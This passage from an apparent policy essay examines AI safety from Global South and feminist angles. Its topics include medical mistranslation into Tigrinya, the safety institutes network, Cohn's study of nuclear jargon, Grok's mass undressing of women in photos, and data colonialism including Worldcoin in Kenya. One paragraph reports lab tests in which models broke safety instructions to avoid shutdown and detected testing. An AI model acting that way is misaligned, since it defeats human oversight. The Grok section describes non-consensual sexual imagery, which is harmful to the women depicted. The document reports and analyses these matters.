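Suppose a clinic in northern Ethiopia uses an AI model that has passed every frontier test. Testers found that it would not help anyone make a pathogen or break into a power station, and that it did not lie to them. A doctor asks it to translate a patient's discharge instructions into Tigrinya, a language with seven to nine million speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. The model mistranslates them, and the patient reads that the hospital has given her intravenous insecticide and is sending her home with more to take by mouth.

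Although the model in this story is hypothetical, Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues (2025) found the same mistranslation in Google Translate. In *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages*, they chose this general-purpose tool because doctors use it with patients. Google Translate consistently turned "antibiotics" into the Tigrinya for "insecticide". It also turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "gonorrhoea" into "diabetes".

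The researchers took English sentences from World Health Organization documents and hospital discharge summaries, and used Google Translate to translate them into Tigrinya or Amharic and back into English. Software scored how much each result differed from the original. The researchers sampled 500 sentences for each language from the low, middle and high ranges of that score, favouring those with many medical terms. Native speakers then judged whether each translation kept the original meaning and graded the clinical risk from insignificant to life-threatening, and a physician who spoke both languages checked the grades.

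Translations meant for patients were inadequate in 46.6 per cent of cases, compared with 38.5 per cent for general health information. These figures probably overstate the error rate in everyday use, because the researchers deliberately included sentences that had translated badly. Only 6 per cent of translations were inadequate in a small pilot with Arabic, which has far more text for a system to learn from.

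An ordinary test, in which a Tigrinya speaker with clinical training reads a few hundred translated medical sentences, would therefore have caught the error. Translating back into English helps to find suspicious sentences but isn't enough. A system that has learned to pair the wrong Tigrinya word with "antibiotic" may turn that word back into "antibiotic", and a doctor who reads only English wouldn't notice the mistake. Nigatu and colleagues also tried two other methods, rewording the English before translating it and translating by way of Arabic. Both fixed some errors, but neither corrected the insecticide error.

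*OpenWHO* (2025) introduced a collection of 26,824 professionally translated health sentences and found that large language models beat older translation systems in languages with little training data. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) reports a test of four commercial systems on sentences about pandemics, in languages spoken by the people the next pandemic is likely to hit hardest. Researchers therefore already have suitable tests, but no one can make a company run them before a hospital relies on its product.

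The example fits Orembo's distinction imperfectly. She counts a medical translation model that fails in an untested language as a deployment risk, and attributes such failures to changes in the relationships around a model while the model stays the same. But this fault lies in the system itself. The discharge summaries came from a hospital in Boston, and a Tigrinya speaker there would have read the same words as one in Ethiopia. Only the chance that an interpreter or a bilingual nurse notices the error in time varies from place to place. The bank in Nairobi is a clearer case of deployment risk.

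### What the AI safety institutes test, and for whom

The AI safety institutes concentrate on the dangers in Orembo's first category. They examine whether a model can help someone make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks, deceive its evaluators or act autonomously in unsafe ways. Their international network has also published a list of agreed practices and open questions for automated evaluation, according to a notice from NIST, the US standards agency, titled *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. Automated tests are easy to repeat, but scoring a translation automatically usually requires a correct version to compare it with, which Nigatu and colleagues did not have for Tigrinya.

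Institutes mostly get access to company models through voluntary arrangements, some of which let them test a model before its public release. The United Nations panel found that companies largely design the safety tests themselves and that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share, although the law requires some disclosures. The panel contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, which are assessed independently. A government that joins the network therefore shares in access that is quite limited.

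Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) lists the network's ten members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Britain has coordinated the network since it was renamed in December 2025, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Kenya is the only member clearly in the Global South, though some writers would also count Singapore, which is richer than most of the North. China, India and all Latin American countries are absent.

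India is not a member of the network, although it launched an institute in January 2025 and was the first Global Majority country to do so, according to Okolo (2025) in *A new writing series*. If that is right, Kenya joined the network before it had an institute of its own. Orembo welcomes Kenya's membership and the regulatory sandbox its Communications Authority has set up to supervise new AI applications, but thinks the country still needs the technical capacity to test imported frontier systems independently.

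Researchers from the South have begun to organise their own tests. On 20 February 2026, during the AI summit in New Delhi, they launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) names its founders as Digital Futures Lab, the responsible AI centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, the Global Center for AI Governance, ITS Rio and the International Innovation Corps. They announced five projects for the first year:

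- benchmarks for AI in many languages;
- a classification of gendered harms, for use in reporting incidents;
- guidelines for governments that buy AI;
- better methods of evaluation, including a study of effects on labour markets in the South;
- an assessment of whether AI health tools serve clinicians.

At the launch, Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example of an error such benchmarks should catch. Speakers of some African languages say that a pregnant woman's waters have broken with a phrase that translates literally as "thrown away water", so a system that reads it word for word may miss an emergency.

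The work is hard to scale. Africa has more than 2,000 documented languages, and the Masakhane African Language Hub, one of the main efforts to equip them for AI, works on 50. Natasha Crampton of Microsoft asked how anyone could sustain careful, community-led testing across thousands of languages. Microsoft promised to invest in infrastructure and share data. This will help, but a network that evaluates AI products may find it awkward to depend on a company that sells them.

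Amir Banifatemi, who leads responsible AI at the technology firm Cognizant, raised a different problem: "There is no penalty of not being safe." That makes the procurement guidelines the most promising of the five projects. A health ministry that cannot regulate Google can still refuse to buy a translation tool until a Tigrinya-speaking doctor has checked it. But this would not have stopped doctors from using a free website on their own phones, which is how many of them come to rely on machine translation.

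### Three different complaints

Critics of the safety agenda often conflate three claims, though the evidence for them differs a great deal: that frontier risks are unreal, that they are real but draw attention away from other harms, and that they are real but safety is usually defined too narrowly. Okolo comes close to making all three at once in complaining that the safety debate dwells too much on "speculative existential risks" and plays down the harm AI already does to society.

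Frontier risks are now clearly real, at least where cyberattacks are concerned. The United Nations panel describes how companies used the newest models to look for flaws in widely used software in the spring of 2026. Within weeks, a model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash a machine remotely with two malformed packets. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting it. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April 2026, up from a usual 20 to 30 a month in 2025.

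AI agents' best score on a benchmark for reproducing known software vulnerabilities rose from 22.6 per cent to 83.1 per cent in about a year. Developers thought the new models dangerous enough to restrict their release. The models found real bugs that Mozilla's engineers had to fix, which suggests that the developers' warnings were not just advertising.

The evidence on loss of control is weaker, because most of it comes from laboratories. In laboratory tests, models have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and leading systems increasingly detect when they are being tested. These tests show that the behaviour occurs, but not how often it would occur in ordinary use. The Panel finds that AI is steadily lowering the expertise needed to attack with biological weapons, but says it cannot yet judge the extent of the risk. Human extinction is still a forecast and can fairly be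 called "speculative", which does not mean that it is unlikely.

Good figures seem to be lacking on whether frontier risks draw money and attention away from other harms. Okolo asserts that they do but does not measure the effect. A proper test would compare what governments and foundations spent on addressing discrimination, surveillance or labour conditions with what they spent on the risks of frontier models, before and after the Bletchley summit. Without that comparison, the evidence is indirect and mixed.

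A summit on catastrophic risk does take up some of ministers' limited time. But Oldenburg and Papyshev credit scholars of present harms with informing the European Union's AI Act, which by their account concentrates on such harms. In New Delhi, frontier companies committed to sharing data on how people use their models and developing multilingual benchmarks, so one negotiation served both causes. Money for testing whether AI helps terrorists also probably would not otherwise have gone to checking translations into Tigrinya.

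The complaint that safety is defined too narrowly has the best support. One can accept it without denying frontier risk, and the mistranslated antibiotic shows that a serious danger can fall outside the usual tests. The complaint also holds by the safety institutes' own standards. The Panel reports that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little training data than in English. Someone who wants help with a weapon can ask in any language, so even an institute concerned only with catastrophe would have reason to test in more languages.

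It is harder to say how far to widen the definition. Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, would include environmental damage, bias, misinformation and accountability over a system's whole life. All of these matter, but a laboratory with a few dozen staff cannot test for all of them, and a court or an ombudsman could better handle some, such as the lack of an appeal against a welfare decision. A government could accept Thigo's definition and still give most of the work to bodies other than the laboratory.

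### Why southern countries might care about frontier risk

Some of the strongest arguments for taking frontier risk seriously come from African researchers. In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) consider systems that can do economically valuable work at least as well as people. They expect such systems to be built mainly in the North and to do disproportionate harm in southern countries with weak state institutions, recurring wars or economies built on cheap labour.

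Their economic argument starts from comparative advantage. Many southern countries earn income by supplying cheap labour, including call centres and IT services for foreign firms. If AI can do that work more cheaply, the firms will bring it home and automate it, and the profits will go to the countries that own the technology. Rich countries would lose jobs too, but they could tax the new industry.

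On war, they answer the objection that poor countries could not afford advanced AI weapons by noting that foreign powers already supply drones to the warring sides in Sudan and that prices fall over time. On dictatorship, they point out that an AI system will not disobey an order out of conscience, as a soldier might, and that in many countries corrupt courts and underfunded civil society groups would offer little protection. They also worry about the decline of southern cultures and about AI systems escaping human control.

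Their argument about manipulation is weaker. It relies largely on surveys in which people in developing countries express more trust in technology, and on research linking less education to belief in misinformation. Neither shows that AI could manipulate people in developing countries more easily than people in developed ones.

Most of these dangers are worse where institutions are weak. A surveillance system does more damage where judges are afraid of the president, and automation hurts more where the state pays no unemployment benefit. In Orembo's terms, these dangers are deployment risks of frontier models. This suggests that the two camps agree more than their vocabulary implies, since both expect the same weak courts and regulators to let a technical capability become a disaster.

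A ransomware attack on more than 20 government agencies in Costa Rica in 2022 cost about 2.4 per cent of the country's annual GDP, according to Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025) in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*. Attackers then had nothing like the AI models of 2026. Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan also put the cost of cybercrime to Africa in 2021 at "10%" of GDP, or $4.12 billion, but the percentage must be a mistake, because $4.12 billion is well under 1 per cent of the continent's output.

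Being harmed gives a government a reason to care, but no influence. *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) argues that countries such as India, Brazil and Singapore do have influence, and identifies four sources of it. (The 2024 paper does not count Singapore as southern.) Southern countries may host data centres that developers use to train dangerous models. Their workers supply much of the human feedback that teaches models how to behave. Local developers could adapt openly released models into riskier ones, which gives their governments something to regulate. Southern governments have also often shaped international rules by acting together.

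The first two look less promising than they did in 2023. According to the United Nations panel, the United States and China had 90 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025. Developers are also replacing human labels with synthetic data and automated feedback. The power to regulate how openly released models are adapted matters more now that those models are more capable, but it mainly serves to prevent harm at home, which leaves diplomacy as the remaining option.

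Abungu and colleagues warn that if southern governments come to believe that highly capable AI systems are essential to their development, they might resist limits on the systems most likely to harm them. The warning is based on two earlier negotiations in which arguments about national priorities affected the rules. In patent negotiations, southern governments insisted that public health mattered more than intellectual property. In climate negotiations, the argument was that a move to low-carbon energy would hold back growth.

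Wiaterek and colleagues describe the Africa Declaration on AI, from a 2025 summit in Kigali, as optimistic about development, with comparatively little about systemic risk. They would rather persuade governments that safety helps growth, citing M-PESA, the Kenyan mobile payment service, which spread because its security and institutional backing reassured people. But M-PESA customers find out within minutes whether their money has arrived, while a patient who cannot read English has no similarly quick way to check a translated prescription, and a finance ministry has even less chance of judging whether a foreign model is safe.

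## Feminist analysis of AI security

The quarrel between people who fear frontier AI and people who fear AI's everyday harms has a Cold War precedent. At a women's peace conference in Halifax, Canada, in 1985, middle-class women from Western countries worried most about nuclear war. Women from poorer countries also counted racism, militarism and foreign debt as threats to their security. The American scholar J. Ann Tickner recounts the episode in *Gender in International Relations* (1992), an early and influential book of feminist international relations, and writes that the women nonetheless agreed that security means little if it rests on somebody else's insecurity.

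Tickner argued that statesmen and soldiers had defined security from their own perspective, so it came to mean protecting the state from foreign attack. A woman whose husband beats her, or whose village has no clean water, may live in a state that is very secure by that definition. Tickner wanted the word to cover economic and ecological harm as well as physical violence. She did not think women were naturally peaceful, and warned that believing so makes both women and peace look unrealistic.

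Cynthia Enloe's *Bananas, Beaches and Bases* (1989) began by asking where the women were in international politics. She found them entertaining for free as diplomats' wives, packing fruit for export and selling sex near military bases. Enloe argues that governments and companies relied on this work, and on its staying cheap and out of sight. In AI, the obvious counterpart is data labelling, but another is the unpaid work of repeatedly finding and reporting fake sexual images of oneself.

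### Carol Cohn among the defence intellectuals

The third claim, that expert language makes some concerns sound serious and others soft, comes from Carol Cohn. In 1984 she was one of ten women among 48 college teachers at a summer workshop on nuclear weapons. The lecturers were "defence intellectuals", civilians who moved between universities, think tanks and government and supplied the reasoning behind American nuclear strategy. After two weeks Cohn wanted to know how they could think as they did, and she stayed for a year at the university's centre on defence technology. She attended lectures, talked with analysts, and interviewed graduate students at the beginning, middle and end of their training.

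*Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (Cohn, 1987) describes a professional language full of euphemism. A "clean bomb" released more of its energy as blast and less as radiation, and dead civilians were "collateral damage". The language was also full of sexual and family imagery. An officer invited visitors to "pat the missile" on a submarine. A professor called India's first nuclear explosion "losing her virginity". The only lecture to mention countries outside NATO and the Soviet bloc compared them to children whose parents must set limits.

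Cohn liked many of these men, and she warned against inferring their motives from their metaphors, which came from the wider culture. She was more interested in how the language affected the people who spoke it, including herself. She found the acronyms fun to say. As she became fluent, she grew less afraid of nuclear war and could go days without thinking about the people it would kill.

As an experiment, she also asked the men well-informed questions in ordinary English, and they treated her as ignorant or simple-minded. When she switched to terms like "escalation dominance" and "preemptive strikes", they gave her long, detailed answers, but she could no longer express what worried her. The nearest expert term to "peace" was "strategic stability", which meant a balance of weapons. Anyone who said "peace" sounded like a soft-headed activist.

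Her best example is an argument about arms control. If every missile carries one warhead, and destroying an enemy silo takes two, an attacker uses up more missiles than it destroys. A columnist concluded that "the aggressor ends up worse off than the aggressed". This makes sense only if one counts missiles instead of people, because the attack might have devastated the victim's country with a thousand nuclear explosions and left the attacker's untouched.

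Cohn's study is limited because she observed one American centre, had no comparison group, and did not show that the language changed any decision about weapons. She left open the question of what part such reasoning played in the thinking of the people responsible for building more weapons. Scholars still return to her paper. For example, *The Rational World of Defense Intellectuals—Revisited* (Larkin, 2025) considers its relevance to a new nuclear age.

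### Two AI policy texts in Cohn's terms

Cohn's approach suggests examining which words carry authority in a text on AI, whose safety the writers measure, and which harms their vocabulary leaves out. A researcher learns less from reading published documents than from spending a year with the people who write them, because editors remove most of what officials say informally.

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) has "Winning the Race" on its cover. The introduction opens with a race for "global dominance", recalls the space race and closes with a "roadmap to victory". "Dominance" in AI or technology comes up six times in 25 pages. The plan states that the armed forces must adopt AI "aggressively", and it describes regulation as "onerous", climate policy as "radical climate dogma" and semiconductors as among the most complex inventions "ever conceived by man".

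The plan promises gains to American workers and their families, but it mostly discusses protecting companies, intellectual property, infrastructure and AI systems. It uses "vulnerability" only in a technical sense. In 1984, Cohn noticed that analysts likewise discussed the vulnerability and survival of weapons. The parallel is limited, because "vulnerability" is the ordinary word for a software flaw, and a flaw in a hospital's software can kill patients.

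*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) calls for AI that is "human-centric" and "for the good of all", without the American plan's talk of a race and of dominance. The two documents also use "control" differently. In the American plan, controls are mainly meant to keep chips from rivals, though the White House also wants research on controlling AI systems. At Bletchley, governments worried that people might lose control of the AI itself.

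The declaration singles out cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and mentions fairness and bias mitigation in a list. But "all" does not specify any particular group, and neither text mentions women, girls or gender.

At the Bletchley summit, governments noted "unforeseen risks" from AI's ability to manipulate content or generate deceptive content, but one such risk, fake porn, had been predicted years earlier. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technologies behind fake intimate images, cites a Verge article from December 2017 headlined "AI tools will make it easy to create fake porn of just about anybody". "Deceptive" is also the wrong word for this harm, because a fake nude can humiliate a schoolgirl even when everyone who sees it knows it is fake.

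The White House mentions sexual deepfakes once in its AI plan. It notes that President Trump signed the Take It Down Act and says that "additional action is needed", but the three recommendations that follow all concern fake evidence in legal proceedings. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, criticised the lack of a concrete plan for the women and children whom deepfakes disproportionately affect. The White House plan also directs the US standards agency to delete references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance on AI risk.

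In *The Gender Code*, Cupać (2025) examined the main international texts for explicit mentions of gender and for broader principles, such as fairness, that might cover it. The table combines some of her findings with the two texts above.

| Text | Year | Explicit treatment of gender |
|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | 2019, amended 2024 | One mention, in a list of inequalities to reduce |
| UNESCO Recommendation | 2021 | A policy area of its own, covering pay gaps, stereotypes and women's part in developing AI |
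| G7 Hiroshima principles and code of conduct | 2023 | None |
| Bletchley Declaration | 2023 | None |
| EU AI Act | 2024 | Several mentions, including gender equality and gender balance |
| Council of Europe convention | 2024 | Gender equality, in the article on equality and discrimination |
| America's AI Action Plan | 2025 | None |

Cupać sees a trend from implicit to explicit treatment of gender, which political backlash could reverse. The dates fit this trend only loosely, since the G7 and Bletchley texts came two years after UNESCO's. The subject of a text seems to matter more than its date. Governments mention gender when writing about rights and ethics, but mostly not when writing about advanced models or national power. Cohn would have expected this pattern, though seven texts are too few to prove it.

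### What happened on X in January 2026

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X discovered that its chatbot, Grok, would undress people in photographs on request. For *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) collected 20,000 images that Grok had posted between 25 December and 1 January, without filtering for content. An AI model classified them, and a manual check of 100 images gave similar proportions. Just over half showed someone in underwear, a bikini or similar clothing, and 81 per cent of those people appeared to be women. Only 6 per cent of all the images showed public figures, so most of the people depicted were probably ordinary users or minor influencers.

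Only three in ten requesters had a profile picture that showed a face, and 83 per cent of those appeared to be men. In some cases a teenager asked Grok for a harmless picture of herself, then other users asked for degrading versions and Grok supplied them.

According to Bouchaud's figures, roughly 60 per cent of the images of women showed minimal clothing, compared with 40 per cent of the images of other people, including men. Much of the imbalance arose because users chose women as subjects more often.

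Two other counts covered slightly different days:

- The New York Times (2026), in *Musk's AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days*, used two AI models to sort 525,000 images and checked a selection by hand. Its conservative estimate was that 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images Grok posted in nine days sexualised women.
- The Center for Countering Digital Hate drew a random sample of 20,000 images and judged 65 per cent to be sexualised, which implies about three million in eleven days. Its definition covered men and children as well as women, and included swimwear, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*.

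None of these counts established how many of the people shown had consented, but surveys of victims provide some evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2 per cent reported that someone had generated intimate images of them without consent. UNICEF's *'Deepfake abuse is abuse'* (2026) reports a study in 11 countries which estimated that at least 1.2 million children were affected in a single year.

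These figures are more recent than the usual evidence on gender bias in AI. Cupać's main cases date from 2016 to 2018, and one is an experimental hiring tool that Amazon abandoned.

The Grok episode bears on the argument about what safety institutes should test. Whether a model will digitally undress a stranger depends on the model and its filters, and a tester could have checked this in an afternoon with a consenting colleague's photograph. The International AI Safety Report covers such images, so experts on frontier risk know about them. In the United States, Trump signed the Take It Down Act in May 2025. Its criminal penalties applied at once, but platforms had a year to build systems for removing images, according to Biometric Update. The flood of Grok images came about four months before that deadline.

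### Autonomous weapons and the women, peace and security agenda

Feminist campaigners oppose autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a further human decision, partly because of the danger to men. Ray Acheson of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom argues that such a weapon would have to identify enemies from data about them, and that sex and age would be tempting shortcuts. In 2012 The New York Times reported that the Obama administration was already using a similar shortcut in drone strikes, counting all men of military age in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence later proved them innocent. If people were attacked partly because they were male, Acheson would call it gender-based violence.

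Software that guesses a person's sex already exists, and Bouchaud used some to study Grok's users. Bouchaud's report acknowledges that it treats gender as binary and identifiable from a face or first name, and defends this as a rough approximation for large populations. A few wrong guesses hardly matter in a study of thousands of accounts, but a single wrong guess by a weapon can kill someone.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin, by contrast, has argued that machines might commit fewer atrocities than soldiers do because they feel no fear or desire for revenge. Defenders of the weapons sometimes add that robots do not rape. Acheson replies that sexual violence in war is often a policy, and that a machine would carry out a policy without objecting. This is a fair answer to the point about rape, but it does not settle Arkin's broader claim. The American counting rule was also a human decision, so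 it shows that automation could entrench an existing prejudice and apply it faster, not that automation would create one.

The UN has had a feminist security policy of sorts since October 2000, when the Security Council adopted resolution 1325. The Council asked governments to include women in peace negotiations and protect them from violence in war, and the resolution became the basis of the women, peace and security agenda. The resolution does not mention AI, and the connection between the agenda and AI is still being made. The Georgetown Institute for Women, Peace and Security has called technology-facilitated violence against women "an emerging issue" for the agenda.

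Sexualized deepfakes are relevant to the Women, Peace and Security agenda's goal of participation, because fewer women may want to hold office if being targeted becomes a normal part of it. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* describes one image that showed Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister, in a bikini. But many rich countries have treated the agenda as foreign policy to promote in wars elsewhere, so an attack on a minister in Stockholm doesn't fit easily within it. Autonomous weapons fit more easily, though governments have debated and voted on them mainly as a disarmament question.

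### "Women in the Global South" as a category

Postcolonial feminists object to the habit of looking abroad for women to rescue. In *Under Western Eyes* (1984), the Indian-born scholar Chandra Talpade Mohanty reviewed Western feminist books about poorer countries and found that many of them portrayed the same "Third World woman", who was poor, uneducated, bound by tradition and always a victim. These writers assumed that women formed a group before examining how they lived, then collected examples of their oppression. Western women, by contrast, appeared modern and in charge of their lives.

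Mohanty accepted research across borders and praised Maria Mies's study of lacemakers in Narsapur, India, who worked at home for the world market while everyone, including the women themselves, considered them housewives. Mies showed how that particular belief kept those particular women's pay low. *Rebuilding Trust* (2021), from the group Queer in AI, makes a similar case for AI law. It draws on the legal scholar Angela Harris, who argued that feminist legal theory had relied on a single essential idea of womanhood.

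Feminist analysis of deepfakes involves asking which women are targeted, and where. *My body is not your Porn* (2026), a study of digital sexual violence in South Korea, cites an estimate that more than half of the women in sexual deepfakes are South Korean, and notes that the extent of the harm and a society's response to it may differ by culture. South Korea is rich and has its own AI industry, so poverty cannot explain this high share.

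Governments' motives differ as well. Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to act against Grok, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that southern women are waiting for outside help. But both states also restrict pornography that adults make willingly, so they may have acted as much out of concern for public morals as for consent.

Latin American feminists have applied this kind of analysis to AI. The Mexican scholar Paola Ricaurte describes violence at scale as the result of three linked processes: turning life into data, sorting people by algorithm, and automating decisions so that nobody is responsible for them. In an essay featured in Global Voices' *Stories from 22 January 2020* (2020), Paz Peña and Joana Varon proposed a "transfeminist" approach that challenges racism, consumerism and the division of people into two genders. They wanted to find principles for designing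 an "emancipatory" AI as well as critique existing AI.

One of Peña and Varon's main examples comes from the Argentine province of Salta, where the provincial government worked with Microsoft in the late 2010s on software to predict which girls in poor districts would become pregnant as teenagers. Researchers at the University of Buenos Aires found that the developers had tested the software partly on data used to train it, which inflated its apparent accuracy. Peña and Varon argue that better statistics would not have solved the problem, because the software treated pregnancy as a trait of poor girls and did not cover the boys and men involved or whether the schools taught sex education. The category "women" is too broad to explain who bore the risk, since a wealthy girl in Buenos Aires would never have been in the database.

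### Objections to the feminist reading

Critics make a mistake when they infer that a belief is false because it is expressed in masculine language, and Cohn's warning about motives applies to them. The United States and China may really be in a race, and the use of that word in a White House document does not settle whether they are.

Cohn would reply that she was looking for omissions. The arms control argument was arithmetically correct but left out everyone who would die. Similarly, economists can test the White House's forecast that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards, but the language of racing makes people who ask some other questions, such as whether the technology is worth having first, sound as if they want to lose. Researchers can use Cohn's method to find such an omission, but they need outside evidence, such as the counts of images from Grok, to show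 that it matters.

The Take It Down Act is harder for her theory to explain. Its sponsor, Senator Ted Cruz, used soft language when he spoke of victims, "many of whom are young girls". This language worked, and Congress passed the bill with support from both parties, though it had passed no law to regulate frontier models. A feminist might answer that politicians readily protect girls as victims while leaving women out of decisions about security. That answer describes the American documents well, but it concedes that soft language can win real protection.

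The other common objection is that appointing more women to panels may change nothing. Cohn's evidence supports this objection, since the women at her workshop learned the language and enjoyed it as much as the men did. By Cupać's figures, women make up 22 per cent of the AI workforce and hold under 14 per cent of its executive posts. People who reach such senior posts have usually learned to speak the way others in their field do.

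One reply is that fairness doesn't depend on results. Nobody asks male experts to prove that their presence makes a report better, so it would be strange to ask this of the women on a body such as the UN's Scientific Panel. A second reply is that women may bring useful ties to groups outside the panel. In a 2018 study of 82 peace agreements, Jana Krause and colleagues found that those with female signatories tended to last longer and to contain more provisions for political reform. They attributed this largely to ties between the signatories and women's groups outside the talks. The finding is a correlation, and peace may have been easier to make where women could take part. If their explanation is right, though, adding women to a panel would probably change little if its agenda and contacts stayed the same.

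In *A Feminist Technology Diplomacy*, Stephenson (2026) wants governments to cooperate on making gender-responsive AI the standard for how developers design and use these systems. That would affect the content of rules as well as the membership of committees. As a modest first step, AI safety institutes could add a test of whether new models will generate nude images of real people without their consent.

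## Data colonialism and what it claims

Grok generated images on X that showed real women undressed, often from photographs the women had posted themselves. They had agreed to share the photographs, but not to this use of them. Writers on "data colonialism" would probably see this as a small example of a general practice in which companies turn people's lives into data, use the data for purposes those people never chose, and keep the profits. These writers differ in how seriously they mean the comparison with European conquest.

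### Four versions of the idea

Jim Thatcher and two co-authors introduced the term "data colonialism" in 2016 as a metaphor. Couldry and Mejias read them as following Harvey's idea of accumulation by dispossession and explaining the taking of data through capitalism. On this reading, calling the taking colonial makes it vivid but doesn't identify a further cause.

Michael Kwet's "digital colonialism" (2019) is a narrower and more literal concept. He uses the term for the power of American technology companies in the Global South, particularly Southern Africa, which he regards as a continuation of earlier economic imperialism. He argues that whoever owns the digital systems a country relies on gains influence over its politics, economy and culture.

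Mirca Madianou's "technocolonialism" (2019) concerns humanitarian work. Aid agencies and their partners collect data on refugees and other recipients, who cannot easily refuse a fingerprint scan when they need food. The organisations extract value from this data and use it to sort people.

Couldry and Mejias make the most ambitious claim, that the taking of data is on a par with the original colonial seizure of land and labour and could lay the foundations for a new kind of capitalism, as that seizure did. In their account, data can be taken wherever people live, and the two centres of this colonialism are China and the West. Their later book *Data Grab* (2024) denies making a "literal comparison" with historic colonialism, according to legal scholar Chinmayi Arun's review, *‘Data Colonialism’ and the Political Economy of Big Tech* (2025). They still claim that a new colonialism exists, not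 just something that resembles one.

| Version | Who takes | Who loses | Remedy it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thatcher and co-authors: a metaphor | Firms in general | Anyone whose daily life produces data | Limits on what firms may collect and own |
| Kwet: digital colonialism | American technology companies | Southern countries | Replacing American platforms |
| Madianou: technocolonialism | Aid agencies, with states and firms | Refugees and other aid recipients | Different terms for aid |
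| Couldry and Mejias: data colonialism | Western and Chinese firms and states | Potentially everyone, and formerly colonised peoples most | A worldwide movement to boycott and tax the firms and reclaim the data |

The choice of version has practical consequences. A government persuaded by Kwet could replace an American cloud service with a Chinese one and count this as progress, while Couldry and Mejias would say that one coloniser had replaced another.

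### The argument in steps

Couldry and Mejias's thesis has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Companies treat data about people's lives as if it belonged to nobody until someone collects it.
2. They collect it systematically, from whole populations.
3. The value goes mostly to owners elsewhere.
4. Law and ideas about progress excuse the taking.
5. Colonial powers took land in this way, so the taking of data is a new stage of colonialism.

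The premise about ownerless data comes from the legal scholar Julie Cohen, who compared it with *terra nullius*, the doctrine by which colonisers declared inhabited land empty. The ideas about progress include the belief that understanding and developing the world requires gathering as much data as possible. Couldry and Mejias interpret this belief as the claim to universal knowledge that Quijano described.

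Arun thinks Mejias and Couldry are too optimistic about law, which *Data Grab* presents mostly as a source of protection. Colonial land seizures and slavery were legal when they happened. Today, weak data protection law lets companies collect what data they like, and contract and trade secret law let them keep it to themselves. Arun prefers the term "corporate imperialism", partly because companies lobby for favourable rules in many countries at once.

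### Iris scans in Kenya

Worldcoin, a project co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI, scans people's irises with a device called the Orb and gives them digital proof that they are human. In Kenya, it offered cryptocurrency tokens worth about 7,000 shillings ($50) for a scan. *Kenya High Court’s Worldcoin Determination*, by CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, reports that over 350,000 Kenyans registered within a week of the launch. They made up a quarter of the project's customers worldwide.

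The Katiba Institute, which litigates on Kenya's constitution, and four other organisations went to court. In May 2025 the High Court of Kenya found that the companies had collected the scans unlawfully (*Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others*, 2025). They had not adequately assessed the risks to privacy, and there was no evidence that they had met the legal conditions for sending the scans abroad. Their agents had often installed the app and accepted the terms on users' behalf. The judge, Roselyne Aburili, also held that consent obtained with tokens was not free, and wrote of "luring desperate and poor Kenyans".

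She ordered the companies to destroy the scans within seven days, under the supervision of the data protection commissioner. Katiba Institute has since welcomed the deletion. Its director, Nora Mbagathi, said that people everywhere, but especially in Africa, "are considered an extractable data source".

The collection was certainly systematic. It is less clear whether the value went elsewhere. The companies were registered in the United States, Germany, the Cayman Islands and the British Virgin Islands, so any profit would have gone abroad, but the court did not examine whether they made any.

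The premise that companies treat data as ownerless fits Worldcoin badly, because the company offered to pay for it. A defender of the thesis could answer that colonisers also bought land, for trifling sums and with documents the sellers could not read. The parallel is fair, but a defender who draws it concedes that the wrong lay in the terms of the deal.

Kenyan groups used a Kenyan statute to stop the companies from taking iris scans, so in the end the law did not excuse the taking. But the commissioner had told the companies to restrict their processing in June 2022, and they replied that they would carry on, so it took nearly three years to get a court order. The order still lets a company scan irises in Kenya if it registers, assesses the risks properly and obtains consent without offering tokens.

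Aburili's decision to let the organisations sue could matter more than the result. Kenya's data protection law lets only individuals complain to the commissioner about the use of their own data, and Aburili allowed the organisations to go to court because they could not complain that way. If the harm falls on a population, as Couldry and Mejias believe, letting organisations sue is worth more than giving 350,000 people separate rights to complain.

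### Health data in return for health aid

After closing its aid agency, USAID, in 2025, the United States began negotiating health aid country by country. Public Citizen's *U.S. Bilateral Health Agreements* lists 36 countries with such agreements by October 2026, 25 of them in Africa. JURIST's *Kenya’s Health Data Deal With the US* (2026) notes that this approach bypasses the World Health Organization and the African Union, through which governments might have bargained together.

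Kenya was the first country to sign a US aid-for-data deal, in December 2025. The United States promised around $1.6 billion over five years, according to African Business' *US aid-for-data deals meet African resistance* (2026). A separate agreement covers data for seven years, and The Standard's *Kenya to share only aggregate health data with U.S. under Sh323bn deal* reports that it comes with $175 million for data systems.

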